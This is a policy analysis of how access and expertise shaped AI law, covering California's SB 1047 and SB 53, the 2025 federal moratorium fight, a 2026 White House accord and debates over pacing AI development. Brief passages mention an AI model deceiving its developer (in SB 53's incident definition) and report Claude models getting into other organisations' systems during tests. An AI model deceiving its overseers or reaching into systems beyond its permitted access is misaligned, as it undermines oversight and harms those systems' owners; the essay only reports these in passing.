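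The Legislature passed both bills by similar margins. SB 1047 passed by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). So the question is mostly why Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

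### How far the substance changed

The table compares the text sent to Newsom in 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the law he signed, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, and some modified versions | Models that took more than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
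| Safety plan | Had to meet a duty of reasonable care; published with redactions | Developer sets its own standards, publishes the plan and must follow it |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
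| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first harmful violation, 30 percent for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
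| New regulator | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

The largest difference was probably SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. A developer could have followed its safety plan and still lost in court after a disaster, because the state's attorney general could argue that the plan was careless. SB 53 lets a developer comply by following its plan, even if the plan is weak. The law may even discourage specific promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

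The penalties also shrank. Under SB 1047, a model with $100 million in computing costs could have brought a first penalty of up to $10 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company big enough to face the law's penalties.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, within 72 hours if the theft had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. It also has an exception much like the one the developer wanted in the incident-reporting example. A model that deceives its developer doesn't count as an incident if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

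The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The breach of Hugging Face that July shows how narrowly the law defines an incident. If the breach injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first public summary isn't due until 2027, so there is little public evidence yet of what the reporting rule has achieved.

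### Famous researchers on both sides

Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with them and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. So did Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image collection helped start the modern AI boom.

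Famous AI researchers were split roughly evenly over the bill, so a lawmaker would have learned very little from counting names. The researchers weren't all answering the same question. Hinton and Bengio mainly warned that advanced AI could be very dangerous. Li argued that the bill would hurt universities, start-ups and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Ng thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. A lawmaker could consistently agree with Hinton about the danger and with Li about the bill.

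A legislative aide could quickly check some of Li's concerns, including whether the bill would directly harm universities. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million for a modified version of such a model, so hardly any university would have had to comply. The shutdown rule applied only to copies that the developer controlled. But the bill would have required developers to consider what other people might do with modified copies. A company could reasonably have decided that releasing an open model was no longer worth the legal risk, which would have hurt researchers who relied on such models. An aide could not rule out this indirect harm as quickly.

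LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is harder to resolve, because all three know the science and they disagreed about the danger itself. The lawmaker should at least conclude that nobody has settled the matter and distrust anyone who is certain, but must still decide what to do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, quote an international panel led by Bengio on this "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may turn out to be useless but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

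### Who lobbied the governor

Three groups sponsored SB 1047 and campaigned for Newsom's signature: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also urged him to sign, as did Elon Musk. After legislators adopted some changes that Anthropic had requested, the company, which would have had to comply with the bill, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

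OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. After the veto, the state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation".

The opponents were better connected to Newsom, who had a long political history with several of them, including Pelosi. But the bill's supporters included Anthropic, Musk and Hollywood actors, who probably had little trouble getting the governor's attention either. The public letters show what each side argued, but not who spoke to Newsom privately or what he made of those conversations.

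### What the veto message argued

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the idea that states should stay out of the subject. He gave three main reasons for the veto:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the public could get "a false sense of security".
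- It ignored how people used a model, and imposed strict standards on even its most basic functions.
- Regulation had to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

The second reason is close to Ng's argument, so the governor may have heard the critics' reasoning as well as their names. But Newsom never mentioned the shutdown rule, the audits or the threat of lawsuits, which were among the provisions companies disliked most. He even said there should be "severe consequences for bad actors".

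The first two reasons also call for different changes, one to cover more models and the other to lighten the rules. SB 53 lightens the rules, but it keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most duties. By Newsom's reasoning, the law should give the public much the same false sense of security.

### The governor's own experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help California write safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Li led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

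The group also included people who were neither critics of the bill nor their friends. It published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. Bengio was among the draft's reviewers, though reviewing it didn't mean endorsing it. More than 60 outside submissions followed, with universities, businesses and civil society groups each supplying at least a quarter. This resembles the useful arrangement in Krishna and Morgan's theory, in which informed people with opposing views can correct each other.

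In their report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which developers disclose their safety practices and outsiders can check them. They found that developers still had much to disclose. In a 2024 index, the major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks.

The report also said that evidence of serious danger had grown since the veto, much of it from the companies. OpenAI, for instance, had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. An admission like this is more informative than the same warning from a campaign group.

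| What the report favoured | What became of it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Public information on safety practices and testing | Adopted |
| Incident reports, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
| Whistleblower protection, possibly including contractors | Adopted for employees who work on safety risks |
| Outside evaluation, and legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators; no audits or legal protection for researchers |
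| Thresholds that don't rely on computing power alone or on generic measures of company size | Computing power plus revenue, with a yearly review |
| Information on training data and on how people use models | Left out, though another California law covers training data |

Legislators copied some of the report's language almost word for word. One of the findings at the start of SB 53, about how policymakers can "align incentives", repeats a full sentence from the report's summary. In another finding, legislators praise the group's "sound principles". These findings impose no duties and mainly show readers, including the governor, where the bill's ideas came from.

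But most of the ideas predated the working group. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The group provided evidence and examples to support these measures, and made them easier to separate from SB 1047's duty of care and ban on dangerous releases. The group, which was led by one of SB 1047's best-known critics, also endorsed the measures.

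### The final cuts

SB 53 became weaker even after the report came out. In July 2025, an Assembly committee added yearly audits, starting in 2030, to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the committee's hearing, explains that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow.

By September, legislators had removed the audits from the bill. The committee's next analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers would now send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their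 assessments.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed as supporting the resulting bill. Among trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and CalChamber, TechNet and another technology association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

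OpenAI and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, both spoke well of SB 53 after Newsom signed it. That is weak evidence that they had changed their minds earlier, because they gave nothing up by praising a law that had already passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to let companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or European ones. The final law partly does this by letting state officials accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting. But people who commented on the working group's draft had also asked for rules that matched those of other governments, so the provision can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

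### A milder bill, a better messenger or different politics

The record best supports the explanation that Newsom signed SB 53 because it required much less of companies than the first bill. The cuts match what the opponents wanted, as we would expect if that were his reason. It would also explain why he signed a bill that did so little about his complaint that only the largest models were covered. He may have changed his mind about that, but it seems more likely that it had mattered less to him than the burden on companies.

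But mildness alone doesn't guarantee a signature. Legislators had also softened SB 1047 before sending it to the governor, who vetoed it. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener also described that bill as merely writing into law what large AI companies had already promised to do. That description fit SB 53 much better, since the main developers were already publishing the kind of safety plans it required.

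A trusted messenger could also have mattered. A known critic of regulation who endorses a disclosure rule should persuade a governor more than a safety campaigner does, because the campaigner would probably have endorsed it anyway. The effect would be smaller if Li had never objected to disclosure. Her main complaints about SB 1047 were about other things.

Cases where the group's advice conflicted with what the trade groups wanted are a better test of its influence. The trade groups mostly got their way on audits and company size. But Newsom never had to choose between the two, because legislators made those cuts to the bill before it reached him. Wiener may have accepted the cuts to avoid another veto.

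Newsom chose a prominent critic of the first bill to help plan the next, so he had probably already decided roughly what kind of bill he could sign. The group may have persuaded him, or it may have given him a respectable reason to sign something he already wanted. Drafts and emails from his office might show which. The sponsors are less likely to explain the different outcomes, because two of the three were the same both times. The third changed from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to the Secure AI Project, another safety group.

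The politics had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and said a California-only approach might be warranted "especially absent federal action by Congress". By September 2025, President Trump had rescinded the main federal order on AI safety. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI and had considered blocking state laws. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He had an obvious reason to say this, as a Democratic governor who was then one of Trump's most visible opponents.

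However, if politics had been enough on its own, Wiener could have brought back SB 1047. Instead, he started with a small bill on whistleblowers and public computing power, and added the disclosure rules only after the working group had reported. The growing evidence of danger can't be the whole explanation either, because it would more naturally have led to a stricter bill than the one Newsom had vetoed, and SB 53 was far weaker.

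New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with New York's reporting deadline set at 72 hours. New York had no panel led by Li, so a governor evidently doesn't need one to sign a bill like this. But the comparison is only partial, because California's law had already passed and would require large developers to publish safety plans from January whether or not New York acted.

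## Who swayed the federal decisions on state AI laws and the 2026 White House accord?

In June 2025, while Wiener was still working on SB 53, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that the White House and the leaders of both chambers also backed it at first. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

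Few lobbies ever have better access than the losing side had. But the winners had powerful allies too, so their victory doesn't show that a good argument decided the outcome, even though a legal analysis of the moratorium's final text had appeared about 30 hours before the vote.

### The last days of the moratorium

A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern taxes and spending. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. His first version would have denied states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband programme. The Senate's parliamentarian asked for a rewrite, so he tied it to a new $500 million fund instead, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*.

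The rewrite didn't reassure opponents. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, thought the new text still put the whole $42 billion at risk. By its reading, if a state took even one new dollar and then enforced a forbidden law, the Commerce Department could take back money it had already promised. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, brought this argument to readers who may have cared more about rural broadband than about AI law.

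By then, 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators had objected to the moratorium. So had 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The end came quickly:

- Friday 27 to Sunday 29 June: More Republican governors and prominent state senators spoke out, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*
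- Sunday 29 June: Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, announced a deal with Cruz. Insurance Journal (2025) reported the terms. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep laws on matters such as child safety and artists' voices if these put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.
- Sunday, 9:55 pm: LawAI published Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025), which concluded that the deal probably wouldn't protect the laws Blackburn wanted to keep.
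- Monday 30 June: Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly phoned Blackburn's office.
- Monday night: Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision.
- Tuesday 1 July, after 4 am: The Senate voted. Cruz himself voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis voted against.

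More than 130 child-safety, consumer and technology groups also signed a letter against the deal, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The signatories attacked the burden clause, which Cruz and Blackburn had announced only on Sunday, so the letter probably came out on Monday and may have drawn on LawAI's analysis, although some retellings put the letter first.

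### One clause and a comma

Arnold and Bullock made a narrow argument about a comma. The deal exempted "generally applicable" laws from the moratorium and listed laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and people's likenesses as examples. The condition about burdens came at the end of the list, after a comma, and they thought a court would therefore apply it to every kind of law on the list, not just the last one.

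Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans AI-generated imitations of people's voices, would then be vulnerable to legal challenge. Nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, so a court could easily call it disproportionate. Even if the state eventually won, companies could probably sue whenever it tried to enforce the law.

Others disagreed. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the new wording as simply naming some kinds of exempt law. Neither R Street nor LawAI was neutral. R Street employs Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, and Transformer names LawAI among the groups that campaigned against it. But the privacy group EPIC (2025) read the wording in much the same way on Monday.

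Blackburn didn't need to trust any of these groups very much. A lawyer on her staff could compare the clause with the ELVIS Act and form a view within an hour or so, whereas no office can check a forecast about AI that way.

### Would the analysis have mattered without Blackburn?

The analysis probably wouldn't have swayed a senator who wanted to suspend state AI laws, since that senator would have seen nothing wrong with a deal that suspended more of them. Blackburn had promised to protect children online and represented a state with many musicians, so she learned from it that she was about to break her word. It changed her belief about what the text would do without anyone having to change what she wanted. That is close to Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as free labour for allies, except that this ally had just agreed to something else.

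The analysis also needed people to deliver it. LawAI posted it online late on a Sunday night, and advocacy groups got it to Senate leaders the next day. The groups could have found the flaw without LawAI, as EPIC apparently did, but a few hours mattered with the vote so close.

The coalition also made the deal less useful to Blackburn. According to Transformer, Politico reported that she had accepted it partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee. But on Monday, many children's safety groups were publicly attacking her compromise. Even if she had thought LawAI was wrong about the comma, she might have decided that the deal would lose her more support than it gained.

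Her own explanation fits both accounts. On the Senate floor, she said there were "problems with the language". *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) prints her full statement, which called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". That could refer to the clause's meaning or to the groups' reaction. She also worried about technology companies exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". LawAI had written about kids and creators, but the concern for conservatives sounds more like Bannon and Davis.

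Those two men have claimed much of the credit. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators, according to TechYes, an average of only 90 per senator. His access may have mattered more than those contacts. Davis says he texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Cruz, however, said Trump had told him on Monday night that the deal was "terrific", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Both accounts could be true if Trump liked the deal but didn't care enough to fight for it.

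Blackburn couldn't have removed the moratorium alone. Republicans held 53 seats, so opponents needed at least four of them even if every Democrat voted for removal. Her fellow Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul also opposed the moratorium, according to UnHerd (2025). The three of them would have brought the total to 50, one short of a majority, so at least one more Republican had to join them, and 17 Republican governors had given senators a reason to. The 99 votes for removal mostly reflect how quickly senators left the losing side. Cruz thought the deal could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support.

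We can learn little from this about the influence of AI safety arguments. Groups worried about catastrophic risks helped build the coalition, and Transformer gives them a lot of credit. But it also argues that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary by someone worried about catastrophic risks, likewise found that the opposition had almost nothing to do with those risks. Blackburn was willing to accept the moratorium as long as she believed it wouldn't harm children or musicians.

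### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In November 2025, technology lobbyists and the administration were trying to put the moratorium into a defence spending bill, according to UnHerd, and Trump was threatening to sue states that passed AI laws and withhold their federal funds. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order asking Sacks and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would override state ones. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* reports that the order also told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Hawley and Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected.

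An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. In May 2026, the prevailing view in the White House was still that the country should keep regulation light and get rid of most state AI laws, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

Sacks and Kratsios needed only Trump's approval for the executive order. The moratorium they had both supported needed around 50 votes in the Senate, where it failed. A coalition of governors, parents and podcasters could frighten enough senators to deny them those votes.

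### The order that Trump didn't sign

In May 2026, Trump was about to sign a different order, which would have asked AI developers to submit their most powerful models for a government safety review. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that many people in Washington thought the order was certain to go ahead. Trump then backed out of signing it. The news aggregator Mentat says in *Killed by three phone calls* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had each phoned him the night before, when some executives were already on their way to the ceremony.

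Bannon lost this time. That same week, he had been one of more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Judging by polls on fears about AI, the public was on their side, including most Republicans. In the Senate, a similar alliance had beaten the technology companies within two days.

The comparison is imperfect because the letter asked for mandatory approval, which went well beyond the voluntary review on offer, and Trump may have had his own doubts before anyone called. The callers also had an argument. Sacks reportedly objected that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory, which is a reasonable prediction whether or not that would be bad. Still, the same argument seems unlikely to have stopped the order if it had come in a memo from a stranger.

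### What the companies signed in September

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it on the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

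- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. The risks to watch include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

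The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding and has no penalties or timeline. It does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The third layer is notable because opponents of SB 53 got outside audits removed from that bill a year earlier. Companies in the industry evidently object much less to an audit when they can choose the auditor and no state official can fine them for skipping the audit.

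Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk, for xAI, signed the accord. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, as Altman was speaking at its developer conference that day. About two dozen chief executives had lunch at the White House beforehand, joined by the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and Lutnick. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). None of the accounts of the drafting mentions an independent researcher or a safety group.

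### From the summer's incidents to the accord

By then, the administration had reasons to act. In July, OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Over the following weeks, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, links the pressure on Trump to these incidents and to local anger about data centres, with midterm elections five weeks away.

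Some people inside the companies wanted much more than audits. More than 1,100 AI company employees asked the government, in the 28 July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

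The employees were speaking against their financial interest, but the executives' support is harder to interpret. Musk had reportedly phoned Trump in May to stop a voluntary review. He may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents, but a company can also favour a slowdown that binds all its rivals while resisting any rule that might bind it alone. Executives also risk little by publicly supporting a slowdown before anyone has drafted a rule.

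The accord's origins help explain why it contains no slowdown. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch, while Huang gathered support. According to Stan, Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

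These sources are anonymous, and some of Politico's may be the same people who spoke to Gold, so the accounts may be less independent than they look. But Zuckerberg's role is fairly well established. Lobbying disclosures largely miss this kind of influence.

*黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays more detail from a Wall Street Journal report. When Amodei raised safety concerns over lunch, Zuckerberg answered that the industry could best deal with them by carrying out the principles. After lunch, a smaller group of executives, White House aides and advisers settled the final principles in the Roosevelt Room. There, Huang and others asked Amodei why he spoke about AI's dangers in such extreme terms. Amodei replied that companies had to be honest with the public about what their models could do.

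Amodei therefore had access, and he knew as much about the subject as anyone else present. He had also dined with Trump two days earlier, when they first met in person. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed a text that left out what he had been asking for and told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start".

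Zuckerberg had a longer relationship with the president than Amodei did and, unlike Amodei, a proposal the president already liked. Meta had suspended Trump's accounts in 2021, but after he returned to office it settled his lawsuit, ended its fact-checking programme and hired executives friendly to him. 凤凰网 says Zuckerberg talked often with Trump and Lutnick, and that he and Huang had become champions of light regulation. Both men are also members of the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks and Kratsios co-chair, according to AInauten's *Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang are part of Trump’s new ‘tech panel’*.

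Events probably explain why there was an accord at all. In May, Trump had dropped even a voluntary review, but in September he endorsed outside audits. The accord also says that companies should make sure their models don't hack into systems, which probably wouldn't have been a priority before July. But the incidents didn't determine the remedy. Lieu and Moran had responded to one with a bill on emergency shutdowns, and Amodei wanted to slow down. Zuckerberg's proposal became the official one because he had a draft ready and could get it to the right people within a week.

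The effect of public pressure is the hardest to measure. The elections and the data-centre protests gave Trump a reason to look as if he was acting, but no account shows that a poll or protest changed the text. The employees' letter had no visible effect on it either. It is also unclear what the president heard in private about the incidents, who told him, and whether his dinner with Amodei affected anything beyond his tone. That Tuesday, Trump called Amodei brilliant and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

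### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and seems to have thought that was enough. Amodei wanted more, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

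Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is plausible, because Anthropic can afford a large compliance staff and a rival trying to catch up may not be able to. The company also has a lot at stake. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

The plan's terms answer much of Sacks's argument. It covers the leading developers, so most start-ups would be exempt, and officials could stop Anthropic's training runs as well as anyone else's. A compulsory wait also hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can use the time to catch up, and in late 2026 that company was often Anthropic. A bill could still prove Sacks right if, for example, it set the threshold low enough to catch small developers or let the largest companies write the tests.

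By the same standard, the accord looks worse than the plan. The head of a company that would have to follow the accord drafted its terms, his peers approved them over lunch, and nobody can enforce them. The objection to AI companies writing their own rules applies to both the plan and the accord, although the accord isn't strictly a case of regulatory capture because it isn't a regulation.

Sacks's charge is about Amodei's motives, not whether the plan would work. A company that stands to gain from a rule may still be right that the rule is needed. To judge the waiting period, Congress would need to know what evaluators could find in 60 days that they couldn't find in 10, and most of the people best able to answer that work for the companies.

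## What can go wrong when access or expertise decides, and what reduces the risk?

Officials who want to know how long a developer should wait before using a stronger model will have to ask developers, who know the most about it. If officials ask only people they already trust, they may never hear from anyone who knows the answer. Relying on either group can lead to bad rules. People have proposed many remedies but tested few of them.

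### Good arguments that never get a hearing

A committee aide with a hundred meeting requests and time for ten will mostly choose people who come recommended. This can shut out good arguments even if well-connected groups are no more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose 40 groups each have a sound point to make about a bill, and 10 of them have contacts on the committee. If the aide sees 8 of those 10 and 2 of the other 30, the committee misses 30 of the 40 points.

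Weak arguments can also win because nobody gets to answer them. The callers who reportedly stopped Trump's order on safety reviews may have had a fair point, but they called the night before the ceremony, which left opponents little time to reply.

A lobby that can draft a bill has a further advantage. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) traces how Idaho came to regulate software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. If judges use such software instead of cash bail, companies that insure bail bonds lose business. In 2019 those companies' trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped write and amend a bill that opened the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature passed it unanimously.

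The bail companies had an obvious motive, but their argument was still good, since a court probably shouldn't rely on software that nobody can inspect. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys told legislators that bias in the software was only "a theoretical potential problem", while the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money. The law did nothing about the unfairness he described.

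Access can also improve what officials hear. In Hirsch and colleagues' theory, lobbyists are useful because they turn away clients with bad requests. But that works only if the politician finds out when a lobbyist has vouched for a bad request, which could take years if the request rests on a forecast about AI.

An obvious remedy is to invite informed opponents to a hearing, and this may have helped in Idaho. The original bill required proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias to find, and people also disagreed about whether anyone could test for it. After the bill only narrowly got out of committee, its sponsor dropped the requirement and kept the part about inspection. The hearing showed that the requirement might have been impossible to meet, but dropping it also removed the part of the bill aimed at discrimination. We can't tell whether legislators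 had learned something or the sponsor had simply given up the requirement to win votes.

### When an ally leaves office

Influence that depends on a relationship can end with an election or a job change. Former Senate aides lose about 24 percent of their lobbying revenue when the senator they worked for leaves office, and a cause that relies on such a relationship can lose far more.

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned a month later that this might permanently stall a Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on their models and computing power. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety". Advocates who had spent two years getting to know Biden's officials had to start again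 with new officials who had little reason to keep their predecessors' work.

New officials should be free to drop their predecessors' advisers, and an election can end an advocate's influence whether it came from friendship or good arguments. But advocates can use a friendship to win a law that outlasts it. SB 53 will stay in force after Newsom leaves office unless legislators repeal it or federal law overrides it, whereas a president can cancel an executive order in a day.

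Governments can also make contacts less valuable by restricting when former officials and staff can lobby. A former chief of staff in Congress must already wait a year before lobbying her old office. A longer wait should reduce the value of her contacts further, because more of her colleagues will have left. Strickland found that turnover makes former state legislators less valuable as lobbyists, but this supports longer waits only indirectly because he didn't study waiting periods.

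A ban on lobbying contacts would still miss people like the unregistered advisers whom d'Este and colleagues studied. A broader ban that kept people out of the industry for three years after a government job could harm AI policy by deterring engineers from taking the job. A three-year ban on lobbying one's old office would deter far fewer engineers, and it would cover the contacts that clients are most likely to be paying for.

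### How AI became a party issue

A cause can also suffer because of who supports it. If only one party's allies speak for a bill, legislators in the other party may oppose it without studying it.

Jacobson and colleagues invited all 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI in December 2021. Only 129 offices in 44 states responded, or about 2 percent. Of these, 65 percent were Republican, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. About two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

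Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed about what to do about AI and whom to consult. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans thought it much more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did. But on AI's ethical and social effects, legislators in both parties ranked academics second on average among seven groups worth hearing from.

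The researchers then examined how three states passed AI laws.

| Law | What it required | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019, pretrial software | Public inspection | Bail trade group for, defence lawyers' group against | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019, hiring | Notice and consent when AI reviews video interviews | No witnesses at the House committee | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021, amendment | Reports on applicants' race in some AI-based hiring | Legislators disagreed over the burden on small firms | A small group of Republicans opposed |
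| Colorado, 2021, insurance | Companies test for discrimination and report results | 12 rights and consumer groups for; insurers and business groups against | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022, facial recognition | Pause on new purchases by police and schools | Six academics for; Clearview AI and a security trade group against | Republicans split |

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped to keep the facial recognition bill from dividing the parties. That is plausible, but the two Colorado bills differed in other ways that could explain the votes. The insurance bill regulated private insurers, who united against it, while the facial recognition bill mostly regulated government purchases, on which law enforcement witnesses disagreed. Debate on the insurance bill also centred on racial discrimination, which already divided the parties. All six academics took the same side, so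 the case doesn't test the value of hearing opposing experts. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, so they would have missed any that died because they had become partisan.

In the Idaho case, an established industry that feared AI persuaded a Republican legislature to regulate it, so industry does not always pull Republicans away from regulation.

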